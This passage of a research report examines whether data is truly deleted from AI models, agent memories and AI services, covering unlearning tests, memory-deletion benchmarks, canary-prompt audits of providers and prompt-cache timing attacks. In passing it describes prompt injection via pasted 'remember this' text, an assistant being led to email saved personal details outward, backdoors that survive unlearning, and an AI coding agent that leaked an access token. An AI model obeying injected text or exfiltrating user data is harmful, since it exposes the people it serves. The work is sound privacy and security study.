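| NPO with ordinary training on other text | 0.4 | 66.0 | 58.6 |

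Rounding adds no information about the books, so whatever came back must already have been in the weights. The model trained without the books shows that rounding alone doesn't raise the score. At full precision, two of the unlearned models recited slightly less than this model did, so a tester who looked only at those scores would have accepted both models. Gradient ascent alone withstood rounding, but only because it had destroyed the model.

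Zhang, Wang and colleagues largely prevented recovery of verbatim text by making larger changes to selected parts of the network. With one method, recitation stayed at 0.0 after the model's weights were rounded, but its score on a test of general facts also fell, from 6.7 to 0.0.

### Looking inside the model

A tester could also try to read the removed answers directly from the activations, usually with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the right answer from the numbers in one layer. Li and colleagues found that neither probes nor adversarial prompts could recover what their method had removed, and took this as evidence that the method was robust.

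Deeb and Roger applied their own test to the model that Li and colleagues had released, and recovered most of the lost accuracy. The two results are compatible because a probe measures only the activations that the network produces for a given question, and RMU scrambles those activations. The weights can still contain the answer if a small change would let the network produce useful activations again. So although a successful probe can show that the model has kept something, a failed probe is weak evidence of removal.

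Retraining tests have limits too. Deeb and Roger note that theirs might miss information if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, because exposing some facts would not expose the others. They made a model that was supposed to hide certain birth years but still give others. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden years from 35% to 83%, so the test can at least detect some selective hiding. No such test can certify removal, because no one can tell from the weights how the provider produced them.

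A hospital that had withdrawn 785 letters could use this design by retraining the model on details from 628 of them and asking it about the other 157. The hospital would need details that nobody could guess, and the provider would have to let it retrain the model. A patient who had withdrawn a single letter could learn much less, because one correct answer might be luck.

### Distillation into a fresh network

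In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked what would happen if unlearning produced exactly the desired behaviour. They trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on both languages until their outputs were almost the same. Judged only by its outputs on such text, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean.

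When the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A fresh network trained to imitate the English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. An arithmetic experiment, where the models had to forget multiplication and division, showed the same pattern. Two models can therefore give almost the same outputs while only one of them retains a skill, which is a serious problem for a verifier who can only ask questions.

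In practice a provider doesn't have a model that never saw the unwanted data. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning methods first and had a fresh network imitate the result. This made relearning much slower, in some cases almost as slow as in a model trained on filtered data. To reduce the cost, they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of a completely fresh network:

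$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha \beta N,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy. Higher values of $\alpha$ made relearning slower but required more training to repair the model. At the strongest setting, the copy was as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, at 60% to 80% of the computing cost.

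No provider would pay to distil a model just to remove one letter. But companies often distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones anyway, and could unlearn a batch of withdrawn data just before doing so. They would also have to delete the old model, which still contains that data.

The evidence is weaker for realistic models. On WMDP, with a Google model of 2 billion weights, the method again slowed relearning, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect that they trained the damaged copy too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google used to train the original. Their tests also removed languages, arithmetic and knowledge of whole subjects, so the method may not work as well for a single record.

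Other approaches still had trouble in 2026. Yoon, Jun and No cite results in which rewording a question, training the model a little more or rounding its weights brought back information it had supposedly forgotten. They also describe tests in which researchers planted harmful examples in the training data to give a model a hidden bad behaviour, and unlearning those examples often failed to remove it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) is a recent attempt to make unlearning withstand retraining.

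### Filtering the data before training

The most reliable way to keep information out of the weights is never to train on it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this for certain knowledge related to biological weapons, using models of 6.9 billion weights trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program searched each document for listed terms and sent those with at least two to a small classifier that judged their content. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8% of all documents. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

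The filtered models scored close to chance on the harder version of the WMDP biology questions, in which a model can't compare the options. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text undid one alternative method, which scrambles activations much as RMU does, but it didn't restore the knowledge in the filtered models. These results are what one would expect if the filtered models had little hidden knowledge to recover.

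Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help a patient who withdraws her letter afterwards. It also depends on recognizing what to leave out. O'Brien and colleagues could accept losing many harmless documents about biology, but a provider that discarded every text resembling a clinic letter would lose much of what it wanted the model to learn. If the provider knows which accounts the letters came from, it could filter by account instead, but this would miss copies from elsewhere.

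### Producing the same content again

A model may produce something very similar to a text it has never seen. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse, because its training data included people's own photographs with Mickey Mouse in them. Similarly, a model retrained without the patient's letter may have learned from thousands of similar letters. If someone tells it her age, medication and the department she visited, it may correctly infer that she has epilepsy.

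Someone can also show the model the information again. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions together with a passage containing the answer, and the models did well. An assistant that retains nothing from the patient's letter will therefore still understand it if she pastes it in again or a search tool finds a copy. Bogen and colleagues conclude that removing data from a model doesn't guarantee anything about its later outputs.

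This is a strong objection to expecting unlearning to keep a fact secret, but many requests have a narrower aim. If the patient's complaint is that the provider trained on her letter without permission, retraining without the letter resolves it. Bogen and colleagues accept that later inferences about her may then be unobjectionable, provided they rest on data the provider had permission to use. Yoon, Jun and No likewise argue that a properly unlearned model should still give an answer it could have learned from other, authorized data.

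Someone who only wants to stop strangers from finding the information may not need it removed. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling in which the European Union's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results in the EU's member states, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. A provider could similarly block answers that connect the patient with epilepsy. This might prevent disclosure, but the filter may need a record of her name and diagnosis to recognize such answers, in which case the provider would have to keep the information she wanted it to forget.

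## Deletion tests on AI agents with stored memory

An agent's stored memory, unlike its model's weights, consists of separate records that software can erase. But the agent writes many of those records itself, often by rewording older ones, so the contents of a deleted record can remain in several others.

### How an agent builds its memory

A consumer assistant typically keeps past conversations and a separate list of saved facts about the user. An agent that does longer jobs may also keep files and task lists, and can read and write in connected applications such as a calendar or mailbox. This can be far more text than fits in one prompt, so the software computes an embedding of each item and stores it in a vector index. For each request, it fetches the items whose embeddings are closest to the request's.

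*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes how memory grows in mem0, an open-source memory program for agents. mem0 gives a language model the latest messages and any stored memories that seem related. The model writes new memories, such as facts about the user, and mem0 adds them to its index. Later prompts include these memories, so the model bases some new memories on earlier ones. When Ameur and colleagues ran a similar system on long conversations, the model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 messages.

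The storage software also keeps copies. Databases can leave the text of a deleted row in the file, some indexes hide a deleted embedding without removing it, and backups retain the deleted data. In the version of mem0 that Ameur and colleagues tested, deleting a memory wrote its text into a history table.

### A code word that survives

Suppose the clinic gives the patient a code word, "marigold", which she must say on the phone to hear her test results. She tells her agent the word on Monday and deletes the note on Wednesday.

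| Record | What the model had in its context when writing it | After Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's note: "The clinic's code word is marigold" | (The patient wrote it) | Gone |
| Monday's summary: "Follow-up booked. Code word for results: marigold" | Monday's messages, including the note | Still there |
| Tuesday's task list: "Thursday: ring neurology, say marigold" | Monday's summary | Still there |

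If anyone asks the agent for the code word on Thursday, it can read the answer from either remaining record. The model didn't have the note in its context when it wrote the task list, so software that removed only the records written directly from the note would miss the list. Searching for "marigold" would find both records here, but it would miss a task that read "say the orange flower".

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) describes deletion failures in three commercial products. ChatGPT repeated a fact right after a user had asked it to forget it. Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories but could still use it, because it remained in the chat history. Gemini let a user delete individual prompts, but the information remained in its replies to them. These single examples don't show how often such failures happen.

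### Tracing a leak to one message

An agent that gives the right answer after a deletion might have guessed it. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, rule this out by running each test twice. In one run, the agent receives a message containing an invented secret code, the software builds a summary, and then it deletes the message. In the other run, a neutral message replaces the one with the code, and everything else stays the same. With $N$ pairs of runs, the effect of the message is

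$$\frac{\text{exposed runs that reveal the code} - \text{unexposed runs that reveal it}}{N}.$$

The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, for the code in one plain question. It gave the exact code in 68% of the 200 exposed runs and in none of the 200 unexposed runs. With a second set of codes and wordings, it did so in 64% of exposed runs and no unexposed runs. When the agent kept only the original messages and no summary, it never revealed a deleted code.

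The summary in this experiment was the stored messages joined together, so the code was certain to survive in it. The experiment showed that the model would reveal a surviving copy, but it didn't measure how often an agent would make one. Ameur and colleagues provide some evidence on that. They planted secrets, such as a door code and a manager's invented name, in long conversations and had a model write the memories. A model with 1.5 billion weights copied the exact secret into at least one memory for 14 of 35 planted messages, and one with 7 billion weights did so for 60 of 71.

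Saleh and colleagues also stored codes only in parts, with a region, a word and a number in three separate records. The model had the rule for joining them. Three models reconstructed between 62% and 99% of the codes. When the number was missing, no model produced a complete code, but they still revealed the other two parts in most runs, which a test that counts only complete answers would not detect.

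Scoring errors can hide leaks too. Two models at first scored zero, although their replies contained the code in 77 and 78 of 104 runs, because the scoring program checked a different field from the one the instructions told them to use for the answer. Verifiers should therefore read the raw replies before accepting a score of zero.

Asking an agent about a deleted secret can also restore the secret, because the agent may save its answer as a new record. In one set of runs where Qwen had already revealed the code, it revealed the code again in a new session in 64 of 76 cases when it could not save its answer, and in all 76 when it could. The other two models showed no consistent effect.

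### Commercial assistants after complete deletion

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026, *FORGETMENOT*) audited free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people, each with 83 personal details such as illnesses, family events and income. They gave some accounts these details in ordinary conversation and others in pasted text with phrases such as "remember this", which an assistant might mistake for the user's own instruction.

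The researchers questioned each assistant with all memory in place, after deleting the chats, and after deleting both the chats and the saved memories. They waited 48 hours after the deletions because providers say deletion can take time. The table gives the percentage of replies to direct questions that contained the true detail. The approximate figures for Replika are calculated from averages in the paper.

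| Assistant | Ordinary conversation, chats deleted | Ordinary conversation, everything deleted | Pasted text, chats deleted | Pasted text, everything deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0 | 26.7 | 45.5 | 28.3 |
| Copilot | 24.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 1.9 |
| Replika | about 26 | 13.4 | about 21 | 17.8 |
| Gemini | 10.3 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 7.9 |
| Claude | 10.1 | 0.6 | 19.4 | 5.0 |

Jarin and colleagues chose rare values and used GPT-2 to check that they were hard to predict, so that correct guesses would be unlikely. After complete deletion, ChatGPT still gave details such as ulcerative colitis, the approval of a work visa and estrangement from parents. Guessing is unlikely to explain a rate above 25% on details like these.

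Guessing could explain some of the low rates. Some details, such as gender and relationship status, have only a few likely values. The paper reports no control accounts that had never received the details, so it is unknown how often each assistant would have guessed correctly. The model that scored the replies agreed with human judges 99% of the time, so scoring errors could also produce a rate of 0.6%.

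The Gemini figures are also limited because Gemini's option to delete all saved memories was unavailable during the audit. The researchers could only follow the instructions for deleting chat history, so anything Gemini revealed afterwards doesn't show that complete deletion fails.

Outsiders can't tell why the details remained after deletion. The provider might have kept a summary that users can't see, or the deletion might have taken more than 48 hours. Copilot's results are especially hard to explain, because deleting everything had almost no effect in one condition and removed nearly all leakage in the other. Since the test used only two invented people, that gap could reflect a difference between accounts or dates.

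Users also can't rely on the list of memories that an assistant shows them. After ordinary conversations, direct questions revealed more of the 83 details than the visible lists did, by 21 percentage points on average. Gemini and Copilot displayed no saved details, although both could answer questions about some of the 83. A patient who empties the visible list may therefore leave other stored information in place.

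### Deleting everything a message influenced

One remedy is to record what each memory came from. When Saleh and colleagues deleted every summary linked to the secret message and rebuilt the summaries from the remaining messages, the agents revealed no codes. Their software had a complete record of these links, which an ordinary agent may lack.

Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, builds such a record during a conversation. Whenever the model writes a reply, DeLLM notes which earlier messages were in its context. These links form a provenance graph. The set of messages to delete along with a message $m$ is

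$$\text{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m'} \text{Dep}(m'),$$

where $m'$ runs over all replies that the model wrote with $m$ in its context. For the patient's note, this gives the note, then Monday's summary, then Tuesday's task list. It doesn't matter how any of them is worded.

In an ordinary chat, each reply usually has the previous exchange in its context, so under this rule, removing one message would remove everything after it. To limit these deletions, DeLLM gives the model at most five earlier messages, chosen for their similarity to the new one.

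Ohrimenko tested DeLLM with two small OpenAI models, using facts about 100 invented people. Before deletion, the system correctly answered every question about the facts that users would later withdraw. Afterwards it answered 2.5% correctly, close to the 1% to 1.7% that the same models got right with no memory. An ordinary assistant with memory still answered at least 96% correctly after being told to forget. Deleting by similarity search worked less well, because a search broad enough to match DeLLM's deletion rate reduced accuracy on the facts to be kept from 100% to about 26%.

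A verifier with access to the graph can check that every linked record is gone from the message store. She can also repeat the questions and compare the answers with those of a model without memory. But she has to trust the provider that the graph includes every context the model received. The graph doesn't link the user's own messages to each other, so deleting "I live in Paris" may leave "I usually run next to river Seine", which also suggests where the user lives. Ohrimenko also allows deletion to mean marking a message as unavailable to the model. The provider then still has the text, so this doesn't meet the requirement of non-retention or protect a patient if the database is later stolen.

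### Making derived records unreadable

Ameur and colleagues deal with such a theft by encrypting every record and destroying keys. In their system, Linera, the key for a user's message is a number computed from a master secret. The key for a record that the model wrote is

$$k = H(k_1, \ldots, k_m, r),$$

where $k_1, \ldots, k_m$ are the keys of everything in the model's context at the time, $r$ is the record's own number from the master secret, and $H$ is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. To forget the note, the software replaces the master secret with a version that can still compute every number except the note's. Without the note's key, nobody can compute the summary's key, and without that, nobody can compute the task list's. Encrypted copies in backups become unreadable as well, and the software doesn't have to find them.

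In the test with 71 planted secrets, the researchers gave an attacker every stored file and the current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered the secret or a recognizable trace of it in 70 cases. Giving each record its own independent key reduced this only to 67, because the model's summaries and facts remained readable. With Linera, the attacker recovered none. A looser version of Linera, which linked each memory only to the three most similar items in the context, still exposed the topics of 13 secrets.

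The cost is that Linera also destroys memories that contain nothing from the deleted message. If each memory depends on $f$ messages and users withdraw a random fraction $p$ of all messages, the share of memories that survives is about

$$(1 - p)^f.$$

If an agent deletes every memory that depends on a withdrawn message, and users withdraw 1% of messages, it loses about 4% of its memories when each depends on four messages, but 63% when each depends on 100. In one experiment, an agent that summarized whole sessions and reread older summaries lost 73% of its memories at this rate. One that extracted facts from four messages at a time lost 3.8% and answered questions better. The agent could largely restore the quality of its answers by rewriting the lost memories from the remaining messages.

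The security proof covers only an attacker who obtains the master secret after the deletion. An older copy of that secret would make the deleted records readable again. Ameur and colleagues write that an operator can show that no key to these records exists anywhere, which seems too strong, because a verifier who inspects the current secret can't see whether someone copied the previous one. They suggest keeping the secret in a hardware security module, a device designed to prevent such copying, but the verifier would then need evidence about the device. The verifier also has to trust that no tool read the memory outside Linera and saved the text unencrypted.

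### Repairing a running agent

An agent in the middle of a job has more to forget than its saved memories. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) includes its summaries, tool plans and key-value cache, and requires the agent to behave after a deletion as if it had never received the information. If the information arrived at step $\tau$ and the agent is now at step $T$, the paper proves that exact unlearning means redoing at least

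$$T - \tau + 1$$

steps, unless the software can trace the influence of individual tokens. An agent that read the code word at step 480 of 500 must redo 21 steps, and one that read it at step 10 must redo 491. The agent can keep everything from before it read the word.

In the paper's tests, deleting saved memories alone didn't reduce leakage. Redoing only the affected work gave results that the tests could not distinguish from those of a complete restart, while recomputing as few as one-ninth as many tokens. A verifier could repeat this comparison if she had the agent's inputs and the exact software. But the provider can replay the other inputs only if it has kept them, so it can't offer this kind of deletion and also discard every prompt immediately.

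Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, tries to edit the model's working memory without replaying the conversation. He heads the company developing the method, which labels the cached numbers from each exchange and adds a gate that controls which of them the model uses. To delete an exchange, the software excludes its numbers and recalculates the gate. Someone else can repeat this calculation, and in the tests the two versions produced almost identical outputs.

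This check shows that the provider made the specified edit, but not that the deleted exchange no longer affects the model. The model computed the cached numbers for later messages while that exchange was still in its context, so those numbers may still be influenced by it. Ramesh therefore also compared the edited memory with one rebuilt from the shortened conversation. Across 96 conversations, the model revealed the deleted answer 15 times after editing and 13 times after rebuilding, compared with 54 times when he only told it to forget. Rebuilding didn't reduce the number to zero, partly because the remaining text or the model's general knowledge can supply an answer.

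Edited memory still differed from memory that had never contained the record, which these counts don't show. A membership test distinguished the two somewhat better than chance for each of 16 records, with scores between 0.53 and 0.73. In the version Ramesh timed, the edit took about 25 seconds, while the original model reread the shortened conversation in 0.7 seconds. That version also kept the excluded numbers in memory and only hid them from the model. The visible transcript and any logs have to be deleted separately.

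### Actions already taken

All four systems work on information that the provider's software still controls. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent's persistent state also includes its outside commitments, such as calendar reminders and half-completed purchases, because someone may later need to trace a commitment to the record that authorized it. Deletion doesn't remove what the agent has already sent to others, and the patient may not know what it sent. Jarin and colleagues, for example, got Gemini to put saved personal details into emails to an outside recipient.

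A provider could keep a list of the actions that used each record, so that the patient knows whom to contact after a deletion. She could check the list against her sent mail and calendar, but she couldn't tell from those whether it omits a request the agent sent to another service. The list might also reveal what she deleted. An entry such as "epilepsy follow-up, sent to neurology" would preserve the diagnosis. An entry with only the recipient and the time would reveal less, but she might not know from it what to ask the recipient to delete.

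## Field tests and records of what AI services keep

If a provider never stored the patient's letter, she would have nothing to ask it to delete. Some providers promise their business customers something close to never storing their data. Outsiders have tested such promises by sending bait through live services, and lawsuits and break-ins have occasionally revealed what a service had kept.

### What providers promise

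A provider that promises not to train on the letter may still keep it in a log for years. If it promises limited retention, it will delete the letter by some date but can read it until then. The strictest common promise is zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider doesn't store prompts or responses after processing a request.

OpenAI promises ZDR to eligible customers whose own software connects to its models, but a footnote in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes an exception for images that the company's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps these for manual review because the law requires it to report apparent cases. If a parent sent a clinic's AI assistant a photograph of a child's rash and the software wrongly flagged it, OpenAI would keep the photograph.

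OpenAI relies on automated checks for other kinds of misuse. It describes these checks as compatible with ZDR and is testing a version that looks for patterns across several requests. Anthropic's developer documentation has described a broader exception. If Anthropic flags a session for breaking its usage policy, it may keep the prompts and answers for up to two years, even for a ZDR customer. It may also keep data where the law requires it.

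A provider could keep its promise to store no prompts or responses and still have the letter's contents, in another form, in a key-value cache for minutes or hours. ZDR also can't sensibly cover features whose purpose is storage, such as uploading files for later use.

Some terms permit much more. A personal blog post from March 2026, *What you're actually connecting to when you deploy OpenClaw*, quotes the terms of MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, under which using or disclosing confidential information to improve algorithms "does not constitute a breach of confidentiality obligations". If a tester found that a company with such terms had used her letter in this way, she would have shown that it used the letter, but perhaps not that it broke a promise.

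### A court order to keep deleted chats

Courts can also override a provider's deletion policy. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, the publishers wanted chat logs as possible evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to delete. The order applied to ChatGPT's free and individual paid plans, its Team plan for small businesses, and developers without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement.

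OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, and the court formally lifted the order in October. OpenAI then returned to its usual deletion schedule but had to keep the logs it had already set aside, so a user who deleted a chat that June could not rely on OpenAI's standard promise to remove it within 30 days. Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

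The preservation order didn't affect ZDR customers, because OpenAI didn't store their chats. Not storing the letter therefore has a practical advantage over deleting it after 30 days, since a court could order the provider to preserve it before then.

### Secrets that appear in only one prompt

The most extensive evidence on whether services honour ZDR comes from Dragos, an industrial security company. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the company's researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained canaries, which were links and login credentials that appeared nowhere else.

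KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that some of the credentials were working keys to accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The accounts were empty but logged every attempt to use them. Each key had appeared in only one prompt, so when someone tried a key, Dragos could look up that prompt, along with the model, the privacy setting and the company Dragos had sent it through.

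A lucky guess is not a realistic alternative explanation. If a link contains 128 random bits, someone who tries a trillion links has a chance of about

$$\frac{10^{12}}{2^{128}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-27}$$

of finding it. This makes the evidence much stronger than a model's correct guess that the patient has epilepsy.

A single secret identifies the route a prompt took, but not which company on that route leaked it. Many customers use a router, a service that passes each request to one of several companies that run models. If a prompt goes from router A to hosting company B and then to laboratory C, and somebody opens the link in it, any of the three could be responsible. The tester can send new secrets through A to a different host, and others directly to B. If people open only the links that went through B, the leak is probably at B or C. The tester can then send prompts to C without going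 through B to tell which of the two is responsible.

The tester has to know the routes that requests take, which routers don't always disclose. Dragos included image links that pointed to its own server, so any system that loaded an image revealed its internet address and the time. It also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router wraps the error message it receives from the next system in its own, which exposes the chain. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the team traced about 2,000 routes this way. Several hundred of them ran through a system that nobody could identify, and one seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

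### Break-ins at three providers

Dragos found that attackers were stealing prompts from at least three hosting providers, with the earliest theft in mid-July. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that none of the three knew about the thefts until Dragos told them. Constantin adds that the attackers almost certainly also copied real customers' requests, since the providers handled these alongside Dragos's bait prompts.

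In the largest case, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The requests contained about 200 AWS keys, each sent only once. The attackers tested some keys within hours, then looked for more credentials and tried to create accounts of their own. Altogether, the stolen keys were used in tens of thousands of calls to AWS. KBY Technologies also reports that someone used keys from two providers together from a single rented server, which suggests that one attacker had broken into both.

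Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the attacker was copying requests as they entered the provider's system. That seems plausible, although the provider has not publicly confirmed it. If Dragos is right, a ZDR setting could not have protected those requests, because the attacker copied them before the provider had to decide whether to store them. In the other two break-ins, the stolen requests included some marked ZDR.

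These thefts prove that non-disclosure failed, but not that the providers stored anything. An intruder who copies prompts as they arrive can steal the patient's letter even if the provider deletes it a second later. The provider might then sincerely but wrongly tell her that nobody else had seen it.

### Resellers who read their customers' prompts

Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one open marketplace, which Dragos doesn't name, sellers offer access to models and each request goes to the cheapest seller. Dragos found that some sellers had set a low price, switched on logging and collected whatever customers sent. Some appeared to be individuals at home. A person in France, using a Mac on a home broadband connection, took passwords from two prompts and typed them in by hand to try to log in to Dragos's servers.

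A customer could end up on this marketplace without choosing it. Dragos found that one router was secretly forwarding some of its traffic there, and the operator later told Dragos that it had stopped. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, points out that a privacy setting binds only the company that receives the request. Every later company on the route can see the whole prompt. If the patient's clinic has a ZDR agreement with a router and the router passes her letter to a stranger, the stranger may have made no promise about the letter, even if the router itself stored nothing.

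### Links from prompts marked for zero retention

Dragos also found that a Chinese AI laboratory's systems had been opening the secret links. From July to October, they opened the links in over half of the test prompts that the laboratory's models received, and in about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". They did so even when the prompts went through American companies that resell the laboratory's models. Dragos didn't name the laboratory in its report, but Reuters identified it as MiniMax on 26 November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026).

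An assistant with a web tool may open a link in a prompt immediately because it needs the page to answer, which requires no lasting storage. But if a system opens the link days later, that system or another must have kept it. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports delays of 40 to 130 hours for the MiniMax test links. This is clear evidence that something in the prompts was kept after the requests ended, although it doesn't show that MiniMax kept all of their text.

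MiniMax said in a notice on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, including requests marked ZDR, stored the links in logs and automatically opened some of them. It said that it had recorded only links and internet addresses, and that it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached third parties. Keeping the links still fails the definition of non-retention used here, because a private link is part of the prompt and can be its most sensitive part.

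Two other observations are harder to explain by automatic monitoring. One secret link appeared in a chat on Feishu, a workplace messaging service, 24 days after Dragos had sent it. Within two minutes, people had opened it on three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it had found the rest in a stored copy. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) reports that, after the automatic opening of links stopped on 22 October, someone tried to download private code repositories that the prompts had mentioned. MiniMax's public statement didn't address either event.

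The Feishu message doesn't quite prove KBY Technologies' claim that somebody had a stored copy of the full prompt, because the link logs that MiniMax has admitted keeping would also have contained the complete link. Those logs could also explain the attempted downloads if the prompts referred to the code by its web address. Both events suggest that people, not just a security scanner, had access to the stored data. Someone may even have posted the link in the chat while investigating Dragos's complaint. To distinguish a stored prompt from a logged link, Dragos could have put two secrets in each prompt, one in a link and one in ordinary prose, and watched whether anyone used the second.

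Large American providers also returned to links in Dragos's tests. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) mentions one that opened a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service. This is evidence of long retention but not necessarily of a violation, because a search service might store links as part of its normal work.

### What the companies did next

OpenRouter, one of the routers whose customers were affected, responded on 22 November with *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. An endpoint is the address at which a provider offers a particular model. OpenRouter also notified customers who might be affected and said that the tests had found no breach of its own systems. It had not named the three providers by 1 December, and neither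 OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether they were the three that attackers had broken into.

Three companies have published their own accounts, which Cornelißen summarizes.

| Company | What went wrong | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent accidentally published an access token, and someone used it to download stored samples of prompts | Mainly from four days in June and July, to three models |
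| Phala | An attacker took over a server that lacked the company's full security measures and could read requests during processing | To one model through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax itself | Period not stated |

ZDR would have helped only in the Together case, where the thief took stored prompts. Together has since made ZDR the default for new accounts. At Phala the attacker could read prompts while the server was working on them, and at Novita the prompts went to a company that customers hadn't expected to receive them.

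Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax. It also advised customers of three MiniMax models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed and to replace it. A clinic could replace an exposed password, but not a patient's diagnosis.

MiniMax says it has switched off link monitoring on the routes it has confirmed and has deleted the recorded links. Deleting them was right for customers, but it makes the company's account harder to check. MiniMax could have avoided this conflict by first letting an independent auditor examine the logs to see whether they contained only links and addresses.

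OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to test providers continually, and a provider that has lost ZDR status must pass validation to get it back. Regular testing should catch careless providers and many thieves. However, a deceptive provider could recognize the bait and leave it alone, as with canaries in training data. The tests will work better if the bait comes from ordinary-looking accounts and resembles what customers send.

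### Timing tests for shared caches

Dragos's canaries work only if somebody uses what they read. Researchers can detect one kind of stored copy even if nobody acts on what it contains, because a service produces its first token sooner when the beginning of the prompt is already in its cache.

Chenchen Gu and colleagues used this in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). In their test for sharing between customers, one account sends a long random prompt. A second account then sends a prompt with the same beginning, and the researchers measure the time until the first token arrives. They repeat this many times and compare the results with the times for fresh random prompts. If customers don't share a cache, then

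$$\Pr[\text{time} \le t \mid \text{same beginning}] = \Pr[\text{time} \le t \mid \text{fresh prompt}] \quad \text{for every } t.$$

A large enough difference between the two sets of times is therefore evidence of a shared cache. Because the researchers choose the prompts at random, they can calculate how often the test would give a false alarm, as the hospital could with its lottery of code words.

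Researchers tested 17 AI providers in September and October 2024 and detected caching at eight. At seven of these, including OpenAI, at least one model's cache was shared between customers. The researchers told the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes.

A shared cache can reveal what someone else has sent. An insurer that knows the clinic's standard letter and the patient's name could submit one version of the letter with "epilepsy" and another with "migraine", and see which gets a faster answer. Each version would need enough of the standard text after the diagnosis for the cache to noticeably affect the response time. This attack is fairly difficult in practice, because the insurer must reproduce everything before the diagnosis exactly and send its versions before the cache expires. In laboratory tests of serving software with a shared cache, Guanlong Wu and colleagues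 reconstructed other users' prompts piece by piece, using the order in which the server handled requests (*I Know What You Asked*, 2025).

The usual remedy is to give each customer a separate cache. Outsiders then see no difference in timing, although the provider may hold the cached numbers for just as long. The patient's clinic can still test its own cache by sending a letter, waiting an hour and sending it again. A fast second answer shows that the provider still had something computed from the letter, but a slow one doesn't show that the provider had deleted it, because the request may have gone to a machine without the cached copy.

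### Private data in encrypted reasoning

Customers sometimes store information that they can't read. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and providers often hide this text. A provider that doesn't store the conversation can encrypt the reasoning and return it to the customer's software, which sends it back with the next request. The provider then decrypts it so that the model can use it for the next answer.

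In August 2026, researchers reported that such blocks contained private data that did not appear in the visible transcript. A clinic could therefore review a transcript, find no diagnosis, and still have the diagnosis on file in a block it could not inspect. If the clinic deleted the visible messages but saved the blocks, the information would remain. The clinic might also send the blocks to a contractor with an apparently harmless transcript.

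In such a case, the provider can truthfully say that it has stored nothing, because the only copy is on the clinic's computer, but the provider holds the key needed to read it. A test of the provider's storage would miss this copy, and so would a search of the clinic's files for the word "epilepsy". The clinic has to treat each block as if it contained everything the model had read.

### Copies that nobody uses

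A service can pass a test like Dragos's and still store every prompt. Dragos sent an average of about 1,000 prompts on each of the 2,000 routes it traced. If a provider stores everything and someone visibly acts on one stored secret in a thousand, 1,000 prompts have a 63% chance of revealing the storage, by the same arithmetic as for repeated extraction attempts. If nobody ever acts on the stored secrets, the chance is zero, however many prompts the tester sends. The 63% figure is too high if thieves work in bursts. A tester who had sent all her prompts in early October would have missed the theft in a few short periods later that month.

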